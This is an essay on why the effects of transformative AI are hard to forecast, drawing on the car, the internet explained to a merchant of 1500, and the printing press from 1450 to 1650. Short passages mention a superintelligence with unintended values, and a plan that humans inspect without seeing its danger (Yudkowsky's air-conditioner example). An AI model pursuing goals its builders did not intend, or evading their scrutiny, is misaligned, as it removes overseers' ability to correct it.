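# Why transformative AI is hard to picture: what past technologies show about forecasting unknown effects

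## What transformative AI means, and five levels at which a technology changes the world

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes human life at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The agricultural revolution turned hunter-gatherers into settled farmers. The industrial revolution brought steam power, factories and economic growth that has continued since. People who try to picture a third change of that size usually look to the past. They ask how one would explain the internet to someone living in 1500, or they reason from the effects of electricity, the telephone or the atomic bomb.

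The value of such comparisons depends on which parts of a changed world forecasters foresee and which they miss, and on whether their record should make us more or less confident in forecasts about AI. To answer either question, we first need to specify what people are forecasting when they forecast transformative AI.

### A definition by effect

The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose name has been Coefficient Giving since November 2025. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it there as AI that sets off a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Because that leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a longer version, under which AI qualifies if it fits any of three descriptions:

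- AI that could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, where that technology goes on to drive a transition of the required size.
- AI that could do, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

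Other terms in the field describe what a machine can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence means an intellect far beyond human performance in virtually every domain. The AI Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* points out that transformative AI instead refers to effects on humanity. Karnofsky wanted a broader term. A system that read the scientific literature, generated hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science enough to qualify while lacking many abilities that people have. It would not need consciousness or emotions.

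An engineer could, at least in principle, test a machine for general intelligence in a laboratory, but could not test there whether it is transformative, because that depends on what happens to wages, armies, farms and families once people use it. Forecasting transformative AI therefore means forecasting how society will change, which includes forecasting what the machine will be able to do.

Karnofsky's longer version blurs this distinction a little, because two of its three descriptions concern what AI systems are "capable of", which is again a property of a machine. He thought that anything meeting the longer version would quite likely meet the short one, but granted that neither strictly implies the other. The step from "could do most paid work" to "has changed civilisation" is therefore a separate prediction, and it is the one we might be able to learn about from history.

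In Open Philanthropy's experience, "transformative AI" means a larger change than most people assume when they hear the phrase. They tend to think of the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences, which usually means something much smaller. The organisation charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These changed far more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the later waves of invention known as the second and third industrial revolutions. Open Philanthropy also distinguished when a change becomes inevitable from when people feel it. By 1810 the industrial revolution may already have been bound to transform the world, although most of its effects still lay ahead, so someone living through the decisive years of such a transition might see little of it.

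People also use "transformative" for much milder claims. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) compared four published definitions, found all of them somewhat ambiguous, and noted that consultants and governments were already calling the AI of the day transformative. They proposed three degrees, each requiring a practically irreversible change, meaning one that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. "Narrowly transformative" AI would change a single domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. Plain "transformative" AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI would shift the measures of human progress and well-being themselves, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Open Philanthropy's term corresponds to the radical degree, and this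 report uses "transformative AI" in that sense.

Economists call technologies like electricity general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, describe them as technologies that many sectors use, that have room to keep improving, and that make research in those sectors more productive. Their examples are the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer. The third trait makes forecasting hard. The value of an electric motor depends on the machines that other people design around it, so the motor's maker has to guess what the machine builders will invent, and they have to guess how the motor will improve. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that the difficulty of guessing may slow technical advance on both sides. On this account, poor foresight is part of how such technologies develop, even among the people closest to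 them.

Even a general-purpose technology falls short of Open Philanthropy's standard. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no clear evidence that any single technology has ever produced a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Steam power is the obvious candidate, but historians dispute how much it did alone, and the revolution seems to have come from clusters of technologies together with other social factors. They suggest AI might be an exception because it is more a method for producing many technologies than a single technology. By this standard, the printing press, the telephone, factory electricity, atomic energy and the internet all brought smaller changes than transformative AI would. It is reasonable to suspect that a larger change is harder to foresee, but these smaller cases cannot show that directly.

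### Arrival, spread and aftermath

Arguments about the future of AI often fail to separate when a capability arrives, how fast it spreads, and what the world looks like afterwards. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between capability, deployment and societal transformation. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when people build the capability into widely used products and workflows. Societal transformation begins when it measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics at a significant scale. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both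 be right, since they are predicting different things.

The same people can also give very different answers. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent put even odds on machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, which requires someone to deploy the machines, the median was 2116. Some of the 69-year gap presumably reflects a belief that the technology will spread slowly. Some of it comes from the wording of the questions, which Sarma and colleagues found strongly affects the results of such surveys.

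Most forecasting methods address arrival, and few target deployment or societal transformation, according to Sarma and colleagues. Their descriptions of the methods suggest that this is partly because arrival is easier to score. Models based on computing power estimate when the available hardware will match some anchor, typically a guess at the processing capacity of the human brain. Trend extrapolation follows test scores, or the length of the tasks that AI can finish without help. Prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, need a result that a referee can check, and a test score is far easier to check than a change in the nature of civilisation.

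People disagree about how quickly AI will spread. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Those who expect AI to spread slowly reply that signing up for a service is very different from rebuilding a firm around it. Others expect it to spread quickly because, unlike electric motors, sufficiently capable AI could help remove the obstacles to its own adoption.

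The speed at which a technology spreads also changes its effects. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models an economy in which AI makes existing production cheaper and also makes new products worth attempting. If the gain in efficiency comes suddenly, paid hours of work fall by 4.6 percent at once. If the same gain spreads over seven years, hours fall by a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. A forecaster who knew exactly what AI could do, but was wrong about the pace of adoption, could misjudge the loss of work by a factor of eighteen. This result depends on the assumption that existing products take time to expand. Without it, automation in the model displaces no hours in total.

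Even if we knew exactly when each stage would arrive, we would still know little about what follows. RAND's last stage marks when society begins to change measurably but doesn't describe what it changes into. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate, drawn from eight decades of US census job titles, that roughly 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. Someone in 1940 who knew the year of every future advance in computing would still have had no names for most of those jobs.

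### Five levels, with the car as an example

Science-fiction writers have long worried that a technology's effects are harder to predict than the technology itself, and their favourite example is the car. Garson O'Toole (2025) traced several versions of this idea in *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution*. Isaac Asimov wrote in 1953 that in 1880 it was easy to predict an automobile and very hard to predict a traffic problem. Robert Heinlein wrote in 1966 that he knew of no writer who had foreseen what the car would do to American courtship. In 1972 the editor Gardner Dozois said that most science fiction can predict the car, some can predict the drive-in cinema, and hardly any can predict how the drive-in would change teenagers' sexual behaviour. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Cars and second order consequences*, repeats a saying in which the unforeseen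 effect is Wal-Mart.

All of these express roughly the same idea, that a technology's effects are harder to foresee the further they are removed from the technology itself. Testing this idea requires a way to classify how far removed an effect is, and this section uses five levels.

| Level | What belongs to it | The car |
|---|---|---|
| Device | What the technology itself can do, and at what cost | The engine |
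| Use | What people mainly do with it | Commuting |
| System | The network, infrastructure and complementary inventions it needs or calls forth | Roads, fuel stations, parking |
| Organisation | How firms, workplaces and households arrange themselves around it | The suburban supermarket |
| Institution | Laws, states, churches, markets, professions and norms that change with it | Traffic law, insurance, fuel tax, courtship |

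The system around the car grew enormous. According to a 1969 article recounted by the US Federal Highway Administration, the country's roads already covered as much land as the state of Kentucky, and governments were adding 42,500 miles of Interstate highway. Parking alone takes up 14 percent of the incorporated land of Los Angeles County, by an estimate that Evans cites. The suburban supermarket grew out of this system and required no new feature of the engine. Evans explains that such large shops depend on the difference between land costs and transport costs, and on customers being willing to drive and park. That requires many households that already own cars. At the level of institutions, American governments came to pay for part of their highways with petrol taxes, so a complete forecast of the car's effects would have had to cover public finance.

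These levels are a way of sorting effects, not an established theory. Nobody has shown that change moves through them in order, and a change in the system can also alter use, as when new roads attract new drivers and fill up again. Some cases fit more than one level. An American fuel station earns very little on fuel and makes its money as a convenience store, so it could be placed under the system or under the organisation of retail. Sorting such cases takes judgement, and another reader might place some of them differently.

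The scheme lets us judge a forecast level by level instead of marking the whole forecast right or wrong. Suppose someone in 1880 had predicted that most families would own a motor carriage and drive it to work, and that the streets would be quiet and empty. That forecast would have been right at the levels of device and use but wrong at the level of system.

The sayings about cars are poor evidence that forecasters generally fail in this way, because they were written by people who already knew how things had turned out. Heinlein said only that he knew of no one who had foreseen the change, and one forgotten novel would refute the stronger claim that no one did. Asimov gave no count of predictions. It is plausible that forecasters mostly miss systems, organisation and institutions, but this needs testing against actual written forecasts.

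### Analogies, reference classes and base rates

One way to reason from old technologies to new ones is by analogy. In *Analogy* (2025), the psychologist Dedre Gentner describes an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds between different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. Data centres, for instance, might be to AI what roads are to cars. People often use such similarities to draw conclusions about one case from the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) notes that these arguments support their conclusions to varying degrees but do not make them certain. The comparison with roads may prompt someone to look for AI's counterpart to the suburban supermarket, but it will not show what that counterpart is.

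The other kind of reasoning relies on counting cases. A reference class is the set of past events that a forecaster treats as similar to the one in question, and a base rate is how often some outcome occurred within that set. Choosing the set is harder than calculating the rate, because any event belongs to many sets. A forecaster estimating the chance that an aircraft will crash could use the crash rate for all aircraft, for that model, or for one airline's fleet, and these rates may differ.

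The choice matters a great deal for transformative AI. Karnofsky observed that two transitions of the required size have occurred in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, and concluded that it would be a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented. He did not turn this observation into a rate, but two events in 10,000 years imply a chance of about 0.4 percent in any 20-year period, while one event in 300 years implies a chance of nearly 7 percent. The second figure is more than sixteen times the first because the count starts later, and neither calculation uses any information about AI. Karnofsky's own estimate in 2016 was at least 10 percent within 20 years, based mainly on detailed discussions of recent technical progress with a few advisers.

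A forecaster could also count general-purpose technologies instead of the great revolutions, which would give more cases but of a smaller kind of change. A forecaster who thinks nothing like AI has happened before might refuse to count past cases at all. Sarma and colleagues lean toward this view when they call historical analogies "of limited value" for AGI, but they later use the electrification of American factories to show how far social change can lag behind a capability.

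## Explaining the internet to someone in 1500

Explaining the internet to someone in 1500 is a useful thought experiment. A European listener could compare it with printing, couriers and long-distance credit, but Europe had no electricity and nothing like a computer.

Suppose the listener is a merchant in Antwerp who reads, writes, keeps accounts, and deals by letter with people he rarely meets. Merchants had long worked this way. Francesco Datini, a merchant of Prato who died in 1410, left well over 100,000 letters.

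### What the merchant already knows

Most people would probably begin with the device. Comeau does so in *How to Explain The Internet to someone from the 16th Century*, where he imagines explaining it to Galileo. He starts with a way to preserve the image that a lens projects, followed by images shown in quick succession. Then he describes lightning as a kind of liquid that carries things along wires strung between cities like a fisherman's web. He ends with panes of glass that work like windows, except that people choose what to see through them. Much of the explanation is about television, because the listener has to picture things moving on glass before anything else makes sense.

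After this explanation, Galileo would know something about the glass but almost nothing about what people do with it. The merchant could skip most of the explanation. He trusts a ship's compass, although nobody in 1500 can tell him why the needle points north. He could likewise accept that a letter now arrives the moment its writer finishes it. Most people who use the internet today couldn't explain the device either.

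The internet's main uses are easy to explain to someone in 1500. Email is like a courier who arrives instantly. A web page is like a printed sheet that anyone in the world can read without buying a copy, and an online shop is like a stall at a fair that never closes. Even online payment would seem fairly natural, because he already uses bills of exchange to pay people in other cities without sending coins. A bill of exchange is a letter that instructs a correspondent in another city to pay someone a stated sum.

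Cables and data centres correspond roughly to roads and the stations where couriers change horses, but search ranking is harder to explain. The merchant knows libraries, and perhaps a librarian who can find the right book. He has to imagine a machine that ranks billions of pages within a second, afresh for each question, partly by counting how many other pages refer to each one. The counting would make sense to him, since he trusts a man whom many others vouch for. He would struggle more to see why the order matters so much that shopkeepers pay specialists to improve their place in it, because in his world the difficulty is getting hold of a book at all.

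Passwords are also harder to explain than they seem. Sentries have used watchwords since antiquity, and the merchant closes his letters with a seal. But a sentry who knows his face may let him in when he forgets the word, whereas the machine checks only the password. A thief also has to steal or copy a seal, but he only has to learn a password, which its owner will still remember.

The merchant would find nothing remarkable in how remote work is organised. He directs agents abroad by letter, may buy cloth from weavers who work in their cottages, and probably lives above his own warehouse. To understand why people in the twenty-first century needed a special term for working at home, he would first have to learn about offices, fixed hours and commuting, an arrangement that developed after 1500 and that the internet partly reversed.

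Free services paid for by advertising need a longer explanation. The merchant knows shop signs and town criers, and the English printer William Caxton had printed a handbill advertising one of his books in about 1477. But the merchant knows nobody who gives away goods and earns a living from advertisements. He would want to know who would pay for a stranger's attention. The answer involves millions of households with money to spare, manufacturers who compete for their custom, and records of what each person has read and bought. It also involves scale, because a company earns very little each time someone sees an advertisement but can show billions of them.

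Content moderation resembles the censorship of books, which the archbishop of Mainz had already introduced in the 1480s. The merchant would understand why someone might want to suppress a text. He would be puzzled that a private company does it, usually after publication, under rules it wrote itself and applies in dozens of countries at once. He might ask what gives the company the right to do this, which people still argue about today.

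None of this is beyond him. Where the explanation breaks down, he lacks some intermediate fact, and a patient teacher could supply it.

### What he could work out alone

In the harder test, we tell the merchant only that letters will one day arrive instantly, cost nothing and reach anyone. He must work out the consequences himself.

Someone in 1500 could predict internet fraud with simple arithmetic. Suppose a swindler writes to a thousand strangers with a story about a stranded nobleman, and one of them believes it and sends 100 shillings. If a courier charges a shilling a letter, the swindler spends 1,000 shillings to gain 100. If letters cost nothing, he keeps the whole 100 and has every reason to write to another thousand people.

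Libel and heresy are even easier to predict. People in 1500 already circulated anonymous verses about their enemies. The Florentine authorities had executed the preacher Girolamo Savonarola in 1498, and printers had spread his sermons widely. A merchant who remembered this would expect heretics to use the new letters and the Church to try to read or stop them.

The merchant could also predict some effects on his own business. His agent in Lisbon has to judge the price of pepper himself because instructions take weeks to arrive. With instant letters, the merchant could send orders every day, so he might hire a cheaper and more obedient man. Nobody would profit for long from being the first to hear that a ship had sunk.

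These effects extend beyond the device and its uses. The agent's loss of independence is a change in organisation, and a struggle over heretical letters is a change in institutions. If the merchant can predict both, distance from the device cannot be the only thing that makes an effect hard to foresee.

He would almost certainly not predict the platform company, a firm that brings users, sellers and advertisers together and makes money from their dealings. Starting from his hint, he would probably ask who pays to feed the horses if letters cost nothing. A prince, the Church or a guild would be a sensible guess. It is hard to see how he would think of a company that carries everyone's letters for free and sells shopkeepers the chance to advertise to the senders.

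Yet the merchant would understand a platform company quite quickly if someone compared it to a fair. The lord of a fair provides a site, protects travellers and runs a court for disputes. He may let buyers in free and charge the stallholders. Merchants go to a fair because other merchants go there, which makes a large fair hard to replace. If the merchant also learned that the modern owner keeps a record of every bargain, he would have most of the idea. He already knew about fairs, but he had no reason to pick them, from everything else he knew, as the model for what would happen to letters.

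Understanding an explanation is therefore very different from making a forecast. To follow an explanation, the merchant has to see that each step makes sense. To make the forecast, he has to choose each step himself from a huge number that would make equally good sense, with nobody to correct him. So even if people would have understood something, we can't infer that they could have foreseen it. Nor can we infer from their failure to foresee it that it was incomprehensible to them.

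The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge made much the same distinction in an interview reprinted in Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*. He said that past inventions had all sorts of unexpected consequences, "but those consequences could be understood."

The hint also helps more than it seems to, because someone who knows how the internet turned out chose those three properties for their importance. A merchant who had heard only that men would send lightning along wires could have predicted much less. Definitions of transformative AI give forecasters similar help, for example by stipulating a machine that does most paid work at the same cost as human labour. This lets them reason about wages without knowing how the machine works, but the stipulated property may not be the one that matters most.

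### Can anyone predict new knowledge?

Some philosophers have argued that the merchant's failure was unavoidable. Karl Popper gave the best-known version in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His target was historicism, the belief that social scientists can discover the laws or patterns of history and use them to predict its course. The core of the argument is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
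2. We cannot predict by scientific methods how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Popper held that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. If we could work out a future discovery today, we would already have made it.

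Alasdair MacIntyre turned the point into a story in *After Virtue* (1981), crediting Popper with the type of example. Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody will invent it in the future. Predicting an invention requires saying what it is, and for the wheel that amounts to inventing it.

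The wheel example is convincing partly because wheels are simple. Anyone with wood, tools and a good description could make one. Leonardo da Vinci drew a flying machine with a rotating screw around 1490, but few people would say he invented the helicopter, because he described roughly what such a machine would do without knowing how to make one that worked. People can also predict an invention by its function alone. A physician in 1500 with no notion of an antibiotic could have correctly predicted that someone would find a cure for plague. MacIntyre's argument applies to radically new concepts, and "a cure for plague" was not new.

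Popper acknowledged that his argument leaves room for social predictions of the form "if this happens, that will follow", such as those an economist might test. The merchant's reasoning about fraud has this form. It depends on the price of a letter and the greed of swindlers, both of which he understands, and requires no discovery about electricity. Popper's argument also concerns only scientific prediction, so it does not rule out good guesses, and some people close to the internet did guess well.

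Popper and MacIntyre do rule out working out the content of a discovery in advance, so we can't predict effects that are themselves discoveries. The platform company depended on later inventions, including ways to rank pages and match advertisements to readers. A forecaster who knew everything about instant letters would still have had to invent these to predict it. General-purpose technologies, which by definition prompt further inventions in other fields, should have many effects of this kind.

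This suggests that forecasters may miss effects that depend on a further invention, including a new kind of company or law, rather than effects that are remote from the device. The merchant fits this explanation better, because he foresees heresy, which is at the level of institutions, and misses search ranking, which is at the level of the system and so closer to the device. But he is imaginary, and people who know the answers chose his successes. We can decide between the two explanations only by looking at written forecasts.

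### Other travellers, from hunter-gatherers to goldfish

Writers on AI have moved the traveller to many other dates, and their choice of date often reflects an assumption about AI. If AI differs from earlier technologies only in degree, it may bring more or faster change, but people could still understand the result once someone explained it. If it differs in kind, people might not understand the result even with an explanation.

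Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, imagines bringing George Washington from 1750 to the present. In a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, Urban suggested that Washington might die from the shock of seeing cars, aircraft and a smartphone. He calls the time needed for that much change a "Die Progress Unit". In his essay *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2015), he estimates that one unit took over 100,000 years in hunter-gatherer times. After the agricultural revolution it took about 12,000 years, and after the industrial revolution only a couple of hundred. The difference between these periods is one of degree, since the same amount of shock arrives in less and less time.

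The figures come from Urban's intuitions about who would die of surprise, so they are hardly measurements. Because Urban's unit is based on shock, it also mainly counts changes that people can see. Urban doubts that Leonardo would die if he were brought from 1500 to 1750, and Leonardo would see few astonishing machines. But he would also find western Christendom divided, newspapers on sale and people trading shares in companies. A visitor who only looked around could miss most of that.

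In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) imagines a hunter-gatherer of 15,000 years ago hearing that people will one day live in cities of millions, fly, and carry all human knowledge in their pockets. She writes that he "couldn't even begin to picture" it. That seems too strong for flight, since he had seen birds, but it is more plausible for cities, which require farming, stored grain and some form of government. Qureshi uses the example to introduce a comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which makes AI another change of a familiar kind. She then argues that AI is unlike other technologies because it could replace flexible human labour, which she regards as the main driver of progress. This is a difference in kind, but it concerns what causes change and does not imply that we could not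 understand the outcome.

In *A personal letter on transformative AI*, George Rosenfeld of Coefficient Giving asks his friends and family to imagine all the change since 1500 happening over five years, a hundredfold acceleration. An individual might cope with that pace better than a society would. The merchant could learn what a password is in an afternoon, whereas courts and governments have often needed decades to agree on rules for a new technology. Rosenfeld also expects a break with the past, because earlier inventions complemented human workers and AI might do everything human workers do.

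Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for arguing that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, imagines sending detailed plans for an air conditioner to people in the eleventh century. They build it and are surprised by the cold air, because they do not know how the temperature of a gas changes with its pressure. Unlike the merchant, who knew what the new letters would do but not how they worked, the builders know every part of the machine but not what it will do. Yudkowsky uses this to argue that a superintelligence could use laws of nature we have not discovered, so we might inspect its plan and still fail to see the danger. However, the builders could learn the physics they lack, so the example needs only a large difference of degree rather than of kind.

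Vinge made a much stronger claim. He said that if you brought Mark Twain forward in a time machine, you could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, and he would probably enjoy it, but a goldfish would never understand any of it. Ordinary technical progress puts us in Twain's position, but Vinge thought the creation of minds greater than ours, which he called the Singularity, would leave us as unable to understand the result as the goldfish.

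The remark is often quoted from a 2012 *Wired* podcast, but it is at least fifteen years older. The version in More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* has Twain arriving in 1997. That version probably comes from Natasha Vita-More's interview with Vinge from around that year, published in *Create/Recreate*. Vinge had already expressed the underlying idea in *Technological Singularity* (1993), where he compared the coming change to the difference between humans and "the lower animals", without mentioning Twain or a goldfish. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he called events after that change "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm."

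The animal varies because it only illustrates a gap that nobody has measured. Urban makes a similar comparison for superintelligence in a passage quoted in Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016), which likens us to chimpanzees, who can never grasp that anyone could build a skyscraper. Washington's shock is not evidence that we would be so limited, because if he survived it, he would recover and start asking questions.

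Vinge did offer a reason to expect a difference in kind. He distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong" superhumanity, which would involve more than speed. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight in a thousand years of life. Presumably it would not, so speed alone does not turn one kind of mind into another. But this doesn't show that any mind could exceed ours the way ours exceeds a dog's. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people can in principle understand any explanation, given enough time and memory, so a machine could surpass us only in speed and storage. If Deutsch is right, we could always understand what was explained to us, as Twain could, though we might need much longer than two days.

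The roboticist Hans Moravec gave another reply in 1982, which Vinge recalled in a 2008 interview published in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024). Moravec said that people whose own intelligence rose along with the technology would find the change perfectly clear, and that he intended to "ride that curve" himself. Vinge conceded that his claim that the change would be unintelligible might then be moot. But becoming intelligent enough to follow events when they happen would not make anyone better at forecasting them today.

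Even if explanation failed completely, some forecasting might still be possible. Goldfish can learn to expect food when a person approaches the tank, although they know nothing about people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom went further in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998). He called unpredictability "a very strong claim" because it means that nobody could know much about the world after superintelligence, so nobody would have reason to try to steer towards a good one. He thought that we could predict some things from a superintelligence's goals. If its builders gave it particular values and it was very good at getting what it wanted, the world would come to fit those values, whatever means it used. The builders would have to succeed in giving it the values they intended, and Bostrom allowed that they might make a mistake.

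## The printing press, 1450 to 1650

More than forty years before Martin Luther began the Reformation, which split western Christianity into Catholic and Protestant churches, a friar near Venice warned that cheap printed Bibles would lead ordinary people away from orthodoxy. People who compare printing with the internet often say that nobody in the fifteenth century had any idea what the press would do, and the economist Tyler Cowen has used the example in the debate about AI. The friar's warning shows that this claim is false if taken literally. It is harder to say what else the warning proves, because he was campaigning against printers, not trying to forecast the next century.

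Printers in China and Korea had used movable type long before Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450, but his metal type spread much faster. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) reports that by 1500 printers had opened presses in 205 European cities and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds.

### What people wrote in the first decades

Many churchmen were delighted by printing. The historian Alexander Lee quotes several in Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing*. Giovanni Andrea de Bussi, the bishop of Aleria, called printing a "holy art" in 1468 and said that even the poorest could now build a library. He had a stake in its success, since he edited classical texts for two printers in Rome. The friar Bernardino da Feltre thought that God had shed so much light through print that nobody had an excuse for sin any more. The scholar Benedetto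 Brugnoli said that twenty men could print more books in a month than a hundred could once have copied in a year, which implies that each worker produced more than sixty times as much.

In 1473 or 1474, Filippo de Strata, a Dominican friar near Venice, asked the Doge, the head of the Venetian state, to ban printing. His convent took pride in its manuscripts. He complained that printers sold texts full of errors and corrupted readers with love poetry. He also feared that crude Italian translations of the Bible would encourage ignorant people to interpret it without a priest.

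Even people who liked printing complained about the errors. Niccolò Perotti, an archbishop and classical scholar, found so many in Bussi's edition of Pliny's *Natural History* that he proposed in a letter that the pope appoint a board of learned correctors. The board would have checked every text before a printer could publish it, according to History of Information's *Niccolò Perotti Makes the First Call for Press Censorship*. The historian John Monfasani dates the letter to before August 1470, according to TEXT-inc, a catalogue of fifteenth-century printed texts, though writers often give the date as 1471. In *The First Call for Press Censorship* (1988), Monfasani stresses that the proposal had nothing to do with religion, morals or politics. Perotti published his own edition of Pliny in 1473. A rival promptly accused him of corrupting 275 passages and spreading the errors in four hundred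 copies.

Johannes Trithemius, a German abbot, finished *In Praise of Scribes* in 1492. According to Wondermark's *True Stuff*, he argued that paper would not last as long as parchment, that printed books were ugly and hard to find, and above all that copying sacred texts was good for monks. But Brann (1979), in *A Monastic Dilemma Posed by the Invention of Printing*, counts him among the most vigorous advocates of printing in his time. He used printed books to enlarge his abbey's library, and his defence of scribes came out in print in 1494.

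His worry about paper was reasonable, but he missed what the Florentine scholar Bartolomeo della Fonte had seen, that a work is less likely to vanish if more copies are in circulation. Della Fonte thought printers could therefore "confer eternity" on a text. A parchment manuscript may outlast a paper book, but if it is the only copy, one fire can destroy the work. Modern historians of printing make much the same argument.

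### What followed

Authorities moved quickly to control the press. In 1478 the town fathers of Cologne sued to stop the sale of a book that challenged their authority, and a year later Pope Sixtus IV authorised the city's university to police almost every aspect of the trade. Venice left its printers largely alone until 1515, when it appointed an official to review books. According to Primary Sources on Copyright, the official mainly checked them for accuracy, which was close to what Perotti had wanted. Rome issued its first general Index of Forbidden Books in 1559.

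Copyright took much longer to develop. A printer in Venice obtained a temporary exclusive privilege in 1469, but such privileges at first protected printers, not authors. The Venetian printer Aldus Manutius was still complaining about counterfeiters between 1502 and 1507, and Britain didn't pass the first copyright statute until 1710. None of the early writers Lee quotes predicted that authors would own their works, although della Fonte did expect printing to make authors famous.

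The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the largest claims for printing, arguing in 1979 that it helped cause the Reformation, made the Renaissance permanent and fuelled the Scientific Revolution. Dewar (1998), in *The Information Age and the Printing Press*, summarises her reasoning. Scribes added new errors each time they copied a book, so texts tended to get worse. A printer could improve a text by selling hundreds of identical copies, inviting readers to send in corrections, and putting these into the next edition. Astronomers and botanists could pool observations in the same way. Botanists knew roughly 600 kinds of plant in the Middle Ages and had catalogued some 6,000 by 1623.

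Perotti and de Strata were therefore right about the errors for a while. In 1471 a printer in Bologna issued a very inaccurate edition of Ovid, and because it was the first, it displaced a much better one that appeared in Rome a few months later. Eisenstein herself thought that new ways of seeing the world became visible only a full century after Gutenberg. But the two critics did not foresee that printers and readers would develop a way of correcting mistakes.

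She also explains the Reformation in two steps. Scholars who compared printed Bibles found troubling differences, which encouraged new theology. Reformers could then publish that theology faster than the Church could suppress it. Luther's 30 publications sold more than 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520. Latin works made up 72 percent of the books printed before 1501, but within decades of the Reformation works in German were widely available. Religious competition also helped standardise written German and led Protestant printing cities to open more German schools.

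### Did printing cause these changes?

Other historians doubt that printing was so important. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, who wrote a classic history of the book, called it a "ridiculous thesis" that the Reformation was the child of the press. Printing's effects are hard to isolate because printers preferred large cities with educated customers, and such cities might have grown, or become Protestant, without them.

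Two economists have tried to get round this problem by using each city's distance from Mainz. Gutenberg and his associates kept the recipe for casting type a trade secret, and no printed manual explained it until 1540. The first printers were nearly all Germans who had learned in Mainz or from someone who had, so cities close to Mainz were more likely to get a press early. If closeness to Mainz affected a city's later history only through the press, comparing nearer and more distant cities isolates the effect of the press. Economists call such a factor an instrumental variable.

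Dittmar measured prosperity by population, because few cities have income records from the period. Cities that had a press by 1500 had not grown significantly faster than similar cities over the previous century, but between 1500 and 1600 they grew by about 20 percentage points more. When Dittmar used distance from Mainz to estimate the effect, the estimate rose to 78 points. As a check, he repeated the calculation with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, where Luther taught, and found no significant effect for any. The advantage was mainly in ports, where merchants could benefit most from printed manuals on arithmetic and bookkeeping.

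The larger figure is very imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from about 1 to over 200 percentage points. The evidence that the effect is positive is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular size. Economists have also found no sign of printing in economy-wide measures of productivity.

Rubin applied the same method to religion in *Printing and Protestants*. In the working version (Rubin 2012), he estimated that having a press by 1500 made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, 44 points by 1560 and 29 points by 1600. The published version (Rubin 2014) gives at least 29 points for 1600. Rubin suggests the effect faded because politics mattered more to whether a city stayed Protestant, and because presses had by then spread more widely.

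Rubin's result depends on distance from Mainz having no direct effect on religion, which is open to question. Mainz lay in the Holy Roman Empire, a collection of German states where many cities largely governed themselves, and 50 of the 65 imperial cities accepted the Reformation at least for a time. A city near Mainz was therefore more likely to have both a press and the freedom to change its religion. Rubin controls for other influences, but this may not remove the problem. Cologne was an early centre of printing but stayed Catholic, so having a press did not guarantee that a city would accept the Reformation. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, doubt that the German pattern holds elsewhere. Pettegree also points out, in *Print and the Reformation*, that the Reformation itself affected printing by transforming the market for books.

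If presses helped to make cities Protestant, some of the growth that Dittmar attributes to printing might have come from Protestantism. He found that allowing for distance from Wittenberg barely changed his results, which makes this less likely. But scholars still disagree about what printing caused five centuries later, so even a perfect forecast from 1470 would be hard to judge.

### Using printing to forecast the internet

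In 1998, James Dewar of RAND used this history to forecast the effects of networked computers. He argued that the press was the first true one-to-many medium and that networked computers were the first true many-to-many medium, so their effects should be similarly broad. He concluded that the changes would be as dramatic as those that followed printing, that unintended consequences would dominate, that the full effects would take decades to appear, and that governments should leave the internet unregulated and experiment with policy. He had four weeks' funding for the work and called it "speculation of the highest order".

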